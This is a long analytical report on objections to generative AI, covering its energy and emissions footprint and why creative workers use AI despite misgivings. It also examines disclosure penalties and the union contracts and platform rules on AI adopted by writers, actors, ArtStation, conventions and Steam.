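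Google's figure of 0.24 Wh excludes training, the networks that carry a prompt to the data centre, and the user's own device. By Ostrovsky's figure, which includes development, 50 prompts would use 30 Wh, still only an eighth of the laptop's consumption. The more serious gap is that companies have published measurements for text chat, the common use that takes the least energy, but not for video or agents.

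Google's carbon figure also depends on the accounting method. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt after crediting itself for clean energy it has bought. Using the average mix of the grids where its data centres are, emissions from the electricity would be nearly four times as high, but still tiny, at about a tenth of a gram.

### Total electricity use

Many objectors would accept these figures but say they care about the total. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. Their use had grown by 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as electricity use overall. Growth reached 17% in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that glia.ca cites. The IEA's main projection, from April 2025, is that data centres will use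 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

These totals include everything data centres do, from email to banking. The research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 31% of it for AI servers. In the United States, AI accounts for a few percent of electricity use, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%), according to Ostrovsky, but the power that data centres need has been roughly doubling every year.

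Forecasts of computing's electricity use have been badly wrong before. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben cites the energy analyst Amory Lovins's reminder that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020. Brookings cites an estimate that data centres could use nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026, almost twice what Gartner now expects. These mistakes are a good reason to doubt projections for 2030, but not the growth that has already happened.

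Estimates of AI's emissions also depend on what they include. Ostrovsky cites an IEA report that attributes less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions to data centres, and a small part of that to AI. Kolasi and Damiani (2026), in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, attribute 1.2% of greenhouse gas emissions to AI alone, more than five times earlier estimates, because they include manufacturing and construction. Including these makes sense if people object to building data centres, but comparisons with other industries are misleading unless they include those industries' manufacturing and construction too.

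### Local air, bills and the cost of expansion

The harm is clearest near some data centres. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed gas turbines, according to a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*. The problem may spread, because companies that can't get a grid connection quickly often generate their own power. Glia.ca cites an IEA projection that American data centres will have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030. Many data centres don't expose neighbourhoods to the same pollution, because they are far from homes or use grid power.

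The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. A data centre can lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity, because the utility spreads its fixed costs over more sales. It can raise their bills if the utility has to build power lines and doesn't charge the data centre for them. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

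In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts, though these were forecasts of demand from data centres. The dispute is also about who should pay for expansion, which measurements of electricity use per prompt can't settle.

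### When one person's refusal affects the total

Bahi calculates that a billion people each using 24 Wh a day draw one gigawatt on average, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A billion people sending 50 text prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would therefore draw half a gigawatt. The world's data centres should average about 64.5 gigawatts in 2026, so if all those people stopped, data-centre use would fall by less than 1%, or perhaps a few percent if the true average prompt uses several times as much energy as the median.

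Agents could use much more electricity than text chat. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks and asked for 20 chat answers a day, this would draw 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all data centres combined. People who care most about total energy use therefore have more reason to worry about agents, video and training than about text chat.

One person who stops using a chatbot will not cause a company to cancel a data centre, but on average they save about as much electricity as they were using, which is a small amount. This is true even though companies expand in large steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a company adds a server for every 10,000 regular users. One departure usually changes nothing, but about one time in 10,000 it means one server fewer, so the average saving is one user's share of a server.

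Even that small saving may not happen while computing power is scarce. If a company has more demand than it can serve, the machine time one person gives up goes to someone else. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have limited how fast companies can build, so such shortages may be common now.

Refusing to use AI has a larger effect when the person uses it heavily, pays for it, or decides for other people. Over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, so the company loses no subscription income when they stop. A studio that cancels 200 subscriptions to a coding agent deprives the company of money that would have helped pay for expansion. If the studio's programmers all used agents as heavily as Hausfather, cancelling would also save about 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, roughly the use of 20 American households.

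Someone who gives up a few text prompts a day on environmental grounds is mainly expressing a judgement about the industry, or a wish not to be complicit in its pollution. The decision might also influence others, though the science teacher who spoke to colleagues about water had not heard of anyone trying to change the school district's policy.

Hausfather opposes "guilt or abstinence" even though his own use of Claude Code would cause about 370 kilograms of emissions a year, around 2% of an average American's. He thinks the source of the electricity matters far more than the number of prompts, because running the same work on mostly clean power would cut his emissions by about 90%. He doesn't expect efficiency to solve the problem, because although AI chips can do about 150 times as much computation per unit of energy as in 2016, people have responded by using far more computation. An objector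 could answer that customers have no say in where a company gets its electricity and can only apply pressure by leaving.

### Whether AI can save more energy than it uses

AI might reduce energy use elsewhere, for example by finding wasteful code. For *Integrating Energy Efficiency into Software Development*, Hennig, Schulte and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten software developers, mostly working in Germany, about a proposed AI tool for this purpose. Six raised the energy and resources that AI itself consumes, and four of those six doubted that the tool would save more than it used. The interviews averaged only 22 minutes, and the researchers had introduced the project as an effort to save energy, which may have made the subject more prominent.

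The doubt is reasonable, because the net saving depends on how often the improved program runs. If an agent uses 150 Wh to rewrite a program, the new version has to save 150 Wh before there is any net benefit. Software running on thousands of servers might save that in minutes, while a script that a small studio runs once a week might never save it. The developers wanted the tool to show its savings, and the researchers suggest that it may also need to show its own energy use.

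Energy was seldom a priority in the developers' own work. Only one had an employer that dealt with it explicitly in software development. Another said customers would not pay 20% more for a program that made their phones use less power.

### Showing people the energy figures

Two small studies gave chatbot users information about energy or emissions as they worked. For *From Perception to Action* (2026), Patkar, Rani and colleagues built a chatbot with three modes that used different amounts of energy, and 11 people used it for five days. The chatbot showed an estimate before and after each prompt. Participants sent 56% of their 278 prompts in the lowest-energy mode. The researchers calculate that using this mode and the middle one cut electricity use by 47% compared with always using the most powerful model. Participants did not write shorter prompts.

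The saving was about 145 Wh, or under 3 Wh per person per day, enough to run a 30-watt laptop for about five minutes. It was calculated from token counts, not measured with a meter. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, received daily reminders, and might not have used the most powerful model for everything anyway. The most powerful mode accounted for about 89% of the electricity but less than a quarter of the prompts, so the choice of model for the hardest tasks mattered much more than the choice for other tasks.

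In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would wait longer for an answer that caused less carbon pollution. They gave 89 American computer science students a chatbot with five "eco modes", each slower and cleaner than the one before. Students preferred the mildest mode to the normal one about 45% of the time, but preferred the slowest less than 5% of the time. Those with stronger environmental values were more willing to use the mildest mode, but they too gave up on the slow ones. Nearly two-thirds of the students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

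The students were choosing based on unusually large savings. The researchers estimate that the mildest mode saved about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query, 400 times the total emissions Google reports for a median prompt. They assumed a model that handled one request at a time on four chips, which is far less efficient than a large commercial service. If most students would not wait for savings that large, they would presumably be even less willing to wait for realistic ones.

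Neither study had a comparison group that used the same chatbot without the figures, so they can't show how much the figures changed behaviour. Both studied people who were willing to use a chatbot. Accurate figures might even increase use among people who had cut back because of the bottle-of-water estimate.

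## Why people who object still use the tools

Many people who object to generative AI use it at work anyway. Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), a survey of 882 creative professionals, describes people in the profession using AI tools they don't trust. They may become comfortable with the tools through experience, or they may still object but find it too hard to refuse because of employers, clients and competitors. Two interview studies of people recruited through Chinese social media offer some evidence for each explanation.

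### Whether experience changes people's minds

In *Will potential threats persist?*, Jia, Zhao and Zhang (2025) interviewed 18 creative workers with varied occupations and experience with AI for about an hour each in April 2024, and sorted their accounts into three stages. People new to the tools worried most, and some avoided AI, opposed it or changed jobs. Those who had begun working with it wavered between enthusiasm and fear for their careers. Those who had adapted their work to it worried least. One designer found it satisfying that they and the software could adjust to each other.

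Jia and colleagues spoke to each person only once, so they inferred the stages from people's memories and from comparisons between newer and more experienced users. Experienced users would look more positive even if nobody had changed their mind, because people who dislike the tools tend to stop using them or leave the profession. One participant had already quit programming, expecting AI to take the job eventually.

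People can also become less worried about AI without coming to approve of it. One programmer found that resisting AI made no difference. Another participant guessed that, without ChatGPT, they would now work half as fast as they did before they first used it. An advertising planner avoided sharing professional knowledge with ChatGPT for fear that it would make their job obsolete.

*Where Does the Human End?* asked 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 professionals and 6 hobbyists, the same questions every year from 2021 to 2025, and 13 of them took part in all five years. In 2021 many treated AI as a toy. In 2022, as generated pictures spread online, many became hostile and called the output soulless or a worthless collage. Over the next two years several gave AI limited tasks such as backgrounds, colour references and rough sketches. By 2025 enthusiasm had cooled and criticism had returned, now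 more about pay and identity than about ugly pictures. Jia and colleagues interviewed their participants in 2024, when many of the painters in the five-year study were at their most accommodating, so they would have missed any similar reversal that came later.

The painters' objections about copyright and authorship changed much less than their use of AI. One illustrator complained in 2022 that AI companies were stealing her future opportunities by borrowing from her drawings. By 2024 she found AI "extremely convenient" for backgrounds. In 2025 she was producing three or four concept drawings a day, when one a week had once counted as fast. She earned about the same money, and clients demanded more revisions. Another participant in the study said, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice."

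Professionals tended to hand tasks to AI earlier or more often than hobbyists, who had no deadlines or clients to satisfy and could be more selective. Work pressure may explain this, though professionals may also have had more tasks for which AI was useful. The paper cites Bird, who interviewed ten artists and similarly concluded that market pressure can lead artists to adopt AI despite personal opposition. All ten already worked with AI, so Bird's study shows that some users have misgivings, but not how many people with misgivings end up using AI.

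### Employers, clients and software companies

Employers can require people to use AI. One manager interviewed by Jia and colleagues had done so, and another participant, who had been reluctant to learn Midjourney alone, learned it when the company trained all its staff. Formal requirements are still unusual in some industries (6% of game workers reported one in 2026), but workers can feel pressured without one. An animator and illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that AI was "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory".

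Some firms also track how much their staff use AI, count it in performance reviews or set minimum targets. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of one such target, notes that workers can meet it by repeating prompts or entering ones unrelated to their jobs. A company's usage records may therefore include people who enter pointless prompts to satisfy a manager.

Clients bring AI into the work of artists who would never have chosen it. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. A graphic designer said that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, which she then redoes in her own way. A web developer described clients who build 60% or 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and hire someone to finish it. A client of one of the Chinese painters casually asked whether the team used AI for concept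 sketches, as if it were already standard, while the team was still debating it.

Software companies add AI to programs that people already use, so a designer can start using it without opening an account with an AI company or deliberately deciding to adopt AI. Photoshop's Generative Fill, for example, can add to or replace part of a picture. *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024) studied creative professionals who used the feature and found that its usefulness and ease of use helped them act on their values in some ways and hindered them in others.

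### Competitors' prices

Of Hasan's 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Thirteen were in both groups. Most of the 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or workers in other fields. Five included themselves. Hasan calls their situation the "adoption bind", in which each worker uses AI to keep up, while competitors and clients with the same tools push down the price of the work.

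The freelancers had some reason to worry about demand. Hasan cites research on a large freelancing site, where job posts for easily automated writing and coding fell 21% relative to less exposed work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived. But none of his interviewees said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and only three described price pressure directly. It is plausible that freelancers' use of AI pushes their prices down, but Hasan has not measured this.

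A simple game shows how people who object to AI could still use it. Two illustrators compete for the same clients, and each must decide whether to use AI. The numbers are invented and represent income.

| | Second illustrator refuses | Second illustrator uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| First illustrator refuses | Both earn 10 | First earns 5, second earns 12 |
| First illustrator uses AI | First earns 12, second earns 5 | Both earn 7 |

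If the second illustrator refuses, the first earns 12 by using AI and 10 by refusing. If the second uses AI, the first earns 7 by using it and 5 by refusing. Either way, the first earns 2 more by using AI, and the same is true for the second. Both therefore use it and earn 7, although both would prefer that neither did and each earned 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Ethical objections do not necessarily stop people from using AI. Suppose the first illustrator's dislike of AI lowers the value of using it by 1. Using it is then worth 11 to her instead of 12 if her rival refuses, and 6 instead of 7 if her rival uses it. Both are still better than refusing, so she uses AI while objecting to it. She refuses only if her dislike lowers the value by more than 2. She would count as an objector in a survey of opinions in either case, but her objection would show up in a survey of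 use only if it made her refuse.

Clients can change the outcome by rewarding refusal. Suppose they pay 3 extra to any illustrator who refuses. If the rival refuses, an illustrator earns 13 by refusing and 12 by using AI. If the rival uses AI, the illustrator earns 8 by refusing and 7 by using AI. Both illustrators now earn more by refusing, and the same is true for any reward above 2.

Clients might instead pay the extra 3 only when the rival uses AI, because handmade work stands out more when generated work is common. Refusing would then be the better choice if the rival uses AI (8 compared with 7) but the worse one if the rival refuses (10 compared with 12). Each illustrator would do best by choosing the opposite of the other, so the market would split between handmade and AI work. The illustrators in the survey by Jiang and colleagues whose customers choose them for avoiding AI may be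 on the handmade side of such a market.

The illustrators could also agree to refuse, but each could gain 2 by breaking the agreement. One of Hasan's interviewees described a similar agreement among freelancers in his community, an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. People now charge one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites and AI. Two illustrators who know each other might keep a promise because each could retaliate, but thousands of strangers competing worldwide can't easily do so.

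The game leaves out clients who use AI themselves. Another of Hasan's interviewees, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients offered her less because they could do the work with AI. The claim alone lowered the offer. If clients can generate acceptable pictures, two illustrators who both refuse might earn only 6 each instead of 10. Both would then be better off using AI, and an agreement to refuse would cost them money. Whether creative workers are trapped in a dilemma or adapting to a change they can't prevent therefore depends largely on how well clients can manage without them.

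### Limits people set themselves

People who don't want to refuse AI outright, or can't, often use it only for certain tasks. A few of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed used text tools at work but never image generators. One used ChatGPT to find marketing keywords for Amazon.

The Chinese painters made finer distinctions about which tasks to give AI. One used it for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layout, but never for a character's face, because she felt that designing the face made the drawing hers. A hobbyist always sketched by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, then corrected and finished the picture herself. She used AI for the colours because she always got stuck on them, so deadlines and clients can't explain every case of someone who first refused AI and later used it. Two of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 planned to use AI only in the early stage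 of finding ideas.

A limit tied to a visible step in the work is easier to keep than a general intention to stay in control. Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 125 creative workers, nearly half of them writers and about a fifth visual artists, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many acknowledged that AI had sometimes driven the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

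### Not telling people

In Anthropic's interviews, 70% of the creative workers mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged their use of AI. A map artist didn't want the stigma attached to their business. But 69% of the 1,000 people interviewed from the general workforce also mentioned social stigma around using AI at work, so these figures don't show that creative workers face harsher judgement, though they may.

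Some interviewees had stronger misgivings than fear of gossip. A creative director said, "I fully understand that my gain is another creative's loss," and gave the example of a photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day and no longer got the work. An artist worried about having to sell generated pictures to make a living. Both used AI even though they described the harm that objectors complain about.

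The study is unlikely to have reached people who refuse AI altogether, because Anthropic recruited participants through websites where people do small paid tasks and asked them to discuss AI with its chatbot, Claude. The participants' misgivings are more notable because they come from people willing to talk to Claude, but this sampling also inflates figures such as the 97% who said AI saved them time. Anthropic warns that its sample may lean towards positive views and that talking to an AI may have changed people's answers.

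In an article marked as sponsored, May reports that more than half of the AI users in Envato's survey had used the tools on important client work without telling the client. Like Anthropic, Envato has a commercial interest in presenting AI as normal, and its respondents may include many of its own customers.

In Envato's surveys, daily AI use rose from 49% to 58% in a year, and active avoidance rose from 3% to 8%. The first survey had over 1,700 respondents, according to Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art*, and part of the change may come from surveying different people. If the trend is real, creative workers are dividing into regular users and deliberate avoiders, and fewer are undecided. In the latest survey, 13% of respondents did not use AI at work even occasionally, so most non-users seem to be avoiding it on purpose.

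People who keep quiet about using AI are not always ashamed of it. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers in various fields and surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Sixteen of the interviewees, the largest group, mentioned AI only if the client asked. Five volunteered the information and three would not disclose it at all. Most of those who kept quiet thought AI was so ordinary that announcing it would be odd, like telling a manager which program they used for email, and did not fear a bad reaction.

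About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Nearly two-thirds of freelancers assumed that clients could usually recognise AI work, so they took a client's silence as permission. But clients rated their own ability to recognise it only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. When a client banned AI, freelancers often thought that someone who broke the ban should stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm the misconduct.

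Programmers give similar reasons for not labelling code. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) surveyed 111 developers for *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* and found that 23% never declared AI-generated code. Some had rewritten it so heavily that they no longer considered it AI-generated. Others compared using AI to looking something up in a manual or on a forum, which nobody expects them to declare. Those who did label code wanted to make it easier to check and debug later, or thought it was the ethical thing to do. Many programmers treat a label as a note for whoever maintains the program, while an illustrator who objects to AI may see it as a matter of honesty towards the people whose work trained the model.

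Secret use of AI also makes it harder for clients to reward refusal. In the game, suppose clients pay the extra 3 to anyone who says they don't use AI. An illustrator who truthfully refuses earns 13 if her rival does too. If she secretly uses AI, she earns 15, which is the lone user's 12 plus the extra 3. The reward works only if clients can check whether an artist uses AI, which may be why some artists now record themselves at work.

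### How labels change people's judgement

Experiments that show people the same work under different labels can measure what creative workers risk by disclosing their use of AI.

The largest set of these experiments is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, which covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. Readers seemed to mark the work down because they found it less authentic. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, so they can't show whether readers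 have since become used to AI writing.

Labels also affect judgements of pictures and other material. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as AI-made. In 13 other experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who already suspected it.

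The type of help also matters. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), an experiment with essays and stories, ratings fell most clearly when readers learned that AI had generated new content. Readers therefore seem to recognise the distinction made by writers who let AI correct their grammar but not draft their stories.

Authorship labels can change which work people choose, as well as how they score it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which of two literary passages better matched a given style. When the researchers swapped the labels and credited the AI passage to a human, the share of people who chose it rose to 61.5%.

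Not every experiment finds a penalty for AI labels. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human-written or AI-written, or with no author given. The labels had no reliable effect on average ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. With only about 85 readers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a 6% drop, so it doesn't contradict the larger study, but it does make a very large penalty for short fiction unlikely. Readers who were more positive about AI were also more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written.

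Without labels, people's dislike of AI art has much less influence on what they enjoy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures a human had made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between pictures. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% still picked an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those most positive about it. Because the test did not experiment with labels, it can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or assumed a human had made it because they liked it.

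These studies measure the opinions of readers and viewers who were not paying for the work. A freelancer might accept a 6% lower rating for disclosing AI use if it let them finish in half the time, especially since 81% of the clients surveyed by Hwang and colleagues encouraged some use of AI. In a field where art directors blacklist people for using AI, disclosing it could end a career. In either case, a freelancer whose client can't detect AI can save the time and avoid the penalty by saying nothing, but this misleads a client who cares.

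### Adoption figures and consent

In the game, both illustrators use AI, though both would prefer that neither did. A survey would find 100% adoption, but that would not mean the illustrators approved. High adoption in a real profession can likewise reflect enthusiasm, a manager's target, a client's brief, a feature in Photoshop or fear of a cheaper rival, and a count of users does not distinguish between these reasons.

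Of the creative workers Anthropic interviewed, 68% said AI had improved the quality of their work, and one social media manager was less stressed because it left more time for filming and editing. It would also be wrong, then, to assume that most users are reluctant. Some people who once objected have probably changed their minds, and adoption figures don't distinguish them from people who still object but use the tools anyway.

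Using a tool doesn't mean agreeing with how a company built it. The Chinese painters who used AI to paint their backgrounds still asked whether artists could refuse to have their work scraped. If an AI company cites high use among illustrators as evidence that they accept unlicensed training, it is assuming an opinion that usage figures don't measure.

Surveys could separate these groups by asking users whether they would prefer that nobody in their field, including themselves, used AI. An illustrator in the game would say yes, although she would keep using it if only her rival stopped. Researchers could also compare people who live off their creative work with hobbyists who use the same tools, as the study of Chinese painters did on a very small scale. If hobbyists with similar opinions and tasks used AI much less, the difference would roughly measure how much professional use comes from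 pressure.

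## Bans, contracts and disclosure rules

An illustrator who refuses to use AI can lose work to a rival who uses it, unless a rule binds them both. Unions, websites, conventions, award organisers and software projects have written such rules since 2022, and the rules address some objections much better than others.

### Film and television writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Its contracts already covered authorship, credit and payment for reuse. John Rogers, who co-chairs an AI committee at the guild, told its magazine, Written By, that writers would not let AI "steal our work".

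One danger was that a studio could generate a script with AI, hire a writer to fix it and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains how the 2023 contract prevents this. AI does not count as a writer, so the studio has to treat the person who reworks the script as its first writer for pay and credit. The studio also has to tell that person that the material came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it.

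The 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could let AI companies train on scripts. Under the 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, studios must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment, according to the WGA's summary. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios refused guaranteed payment, a key demand. The notice rule doesn't apply when an AI company scrapes scripts without buying a licence.

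### Actors

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, also went on strike in 2023. Its contracts distinguish between a digital replica, which copies a real performer's voice or likeness, and a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that looks human but isn't recognisable as anyone in particular. Actors wanted control over the use of replicas and feared that synthetics would take their jobs.

The 2023 film and television contract required consent for many uses of replicas but left gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes how the new contract closes some of them.

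| Use | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing a performance into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica the performer already had | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent needed, at least a day's minimum pay, and payments for reuse where a live performance would earn them |
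| Altering a performance within what was "scripted" | Allowed without further consent | Allowed only if the performer had that script by the time of filming |
| Using a synthetic | Notify the union and bargain | Also show that it adds "significant additional value" |

The union was expected to ask for more on synthetic performers. Under a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood, a producer would have paid a fund the amount a union member would have earned for the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

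The contract does not define "significant additional value". A producer has to show that a synthetic offers more than either a human actor or a replica of one. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter studios. That is plausible for a production with a tight schedule. But the rule could become much weaker if the first arbitrators accept modest reasons, whereas a tax would have given synthetics a known price.

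The actors' protection against AI training is as weak as the writers'. A producer must tell the union when it sells performances to an outside company for training a publicly available system, and must discuss payment on request. A studio that trains its own model on its own films does not appear to have to notify the union under this term.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract in June 2026 with 91.42% of returned ballots (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so about 17% of eligible members voted for it. The vote shows little about whether the other members think the AI terms are strong enough.

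Video game performers were on strike for nearly a year before they approved an agreement in July 2025. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the negotiating committee, called AI "the centerpiece of our proposal package" in a Reuters interview carried by TRT World. Companies now need consent to use a performer's replica and must disclose how they use it. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Without that right, a studio could keep using an actor's replica to produce new lines during a strike. Film and television actors won a similar protection in 2026.

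In advertising, the union has used fees to protect jobs. Since 2025 an advertiser that uses a replica in place of an in-person performance has owed at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee, plus the usual fees for running the advertisement (ILN IP Insider, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, 2025). The advertiser might still save on travel and studio time, but not on the actor's minimum fee. California has also passed a law, which the union supported, requiring advertisements to disclose synthetic performers (Law360, *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*). In October 2026 SAG-AFTRA members ratified new television animation contracts (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026), which also expand AI protections (Lang, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, 2026).

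### ArtStation

Freelance illustrators have no union contract like these, so they have put pressure on the websites and events where they find work. In December 2022, users of ArtStation, which hosts the portfolios of many professional game and film artists, protested against the AI-generated images filling the site. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* describes how some wanted labels and filters because they feared that art directors would go elsewhere to hire, while others wanted a ban.

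ArtStation responded with a "NoAI" tag that artists could add to forbid AI training on their work. It did not apply the tag to everyone's work because it thought artists should be free to choose, according to ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022). As a result, work by artists who had never heard of the tag went untagged.

KitBash, a company that sells 3D models, bought ArtStation from Epic Games in August 2026 and changed the policy within weeks. All projects, old and new, now carry the NoAI tag unless the artist removes it. ArtStation is also working with the internet company Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, and says it will not sell or license users' work to AI companies, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*.

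This answers the consent objection for future copying as far as a website can, though ArtStation admits that it can't make public pictures impossible to scrape. Researchers quoted in UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers* describe the existing controls as improvised from older web tools and say none is enforceable enough to give artists what they want. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that artists' reactions mostly ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", since scrapers had already had years to copy the site.

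ArtStation still allows AI-generated images. *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) says the reason is the one question the site doesn't want to answer. ArtStation has promised better ways to find human work but did not explain them when it announced the changes. The protesters who wanted filters in 2022 may therefore get them, but the site has not introduced the ban that others wanted.

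### Conventions and other sites

San Diego Comic-Con, the best-known American comics convention, banned work made wholly or partly with AI from its art show in January 2026. Since at least 2024 the show had accepted AI images if exhibitors labelled them, did not sell them and named any artist whose style they had asked the AI to imitate. The comic artist Tiana Oreglia noticed the rule and wrote to the organisers, and the concept artist Karla Ortiz criticised it on social media. The convention introduced the ban within a day, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*.

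The old rule required disclosure and a form of credit. Ortiz objected anyway, because the show gave AI users space beside artists who had worked hard for a place, and because she thinks image generators exploit the artists whose work trained them. The art show's organiser told Oreglia that he couldn't change the policy until artists complained loudly, so he seems to have needed the protest to persuade his colleagues.

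The Comic-Con ban covers one exhibition, but other conventions apply bans to the whole event or to the "artist alley", where individual artists rent tables. In September 2025 the organisers of Dragon Con, in Atlanta, called the police to escort out a vendor selling AI art. At Fan Expo San Francisco, Oreglia saw AI pictures in the dealers' hall but none in the artist alley.

Some sites regulate only deceptive uses of AI. In October 2026 VRChat (2026), a virtual-reality social platform, barred AI-generated thumbnails that misrepresent what a user has made, after complaints from its community. It gave users seven days to comment on other uses of AI. Nexus Mods, which hosts players' modifications to games, requires disclosure of AI use and lets users filter out AI-made work, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nexus Mods introduces "mandatory" AI disclosures*.

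### Steam's disclosure rule

Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for PC games, turned away some games with AI-generated art in 2023 because their developers could not show that they had the rights to it. In January 2024 it began accepting most such games if their developers disclosed the AI content, which Steam describes on the game's page. The rule informed customers but also made games with AI content easier to sell. In 2025, 10.3% of new Steam releases carried the disclosure, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026).

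Developers complained that the label alone attracted bad reviews. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, said that labels made "no sense" because AI would soon be part of nearly all game production. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule to material that players encounter, so studios no longer have to declare AI tools they use only behind the scenes.

Bazzaz and Cooper compared 166,745 reviews of games that disclosed AI with 341,447 reviews of games known for procedural generation, an older technique in which software builds levels or worlds from rules that designers write. Players recommended the AI games in 68.4% of reviews and the others in 86.3%.

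The AI label probably doesn't explain most of that gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those recommended the game. Excluding the reviews that mentioned AI raises the AI games' rate to only about 69.3%, so open complaints about AI explain roughly one of the 18 points. Some players may have disliked AI art without mentioning it, but the games may also have been worse in other ways. The gap was 8 points among paid games (78.9% against 86.9%) and 33 among free ones (50.1% against 83.1%).

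The comparison group may also make procedural generation look better than it is, because players vote for that tag and are more likely to tag games they know and like. Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for price, time played and whether the game was unfinished, and AI games still did worse. They did not adjust for a studio's budget or skill.

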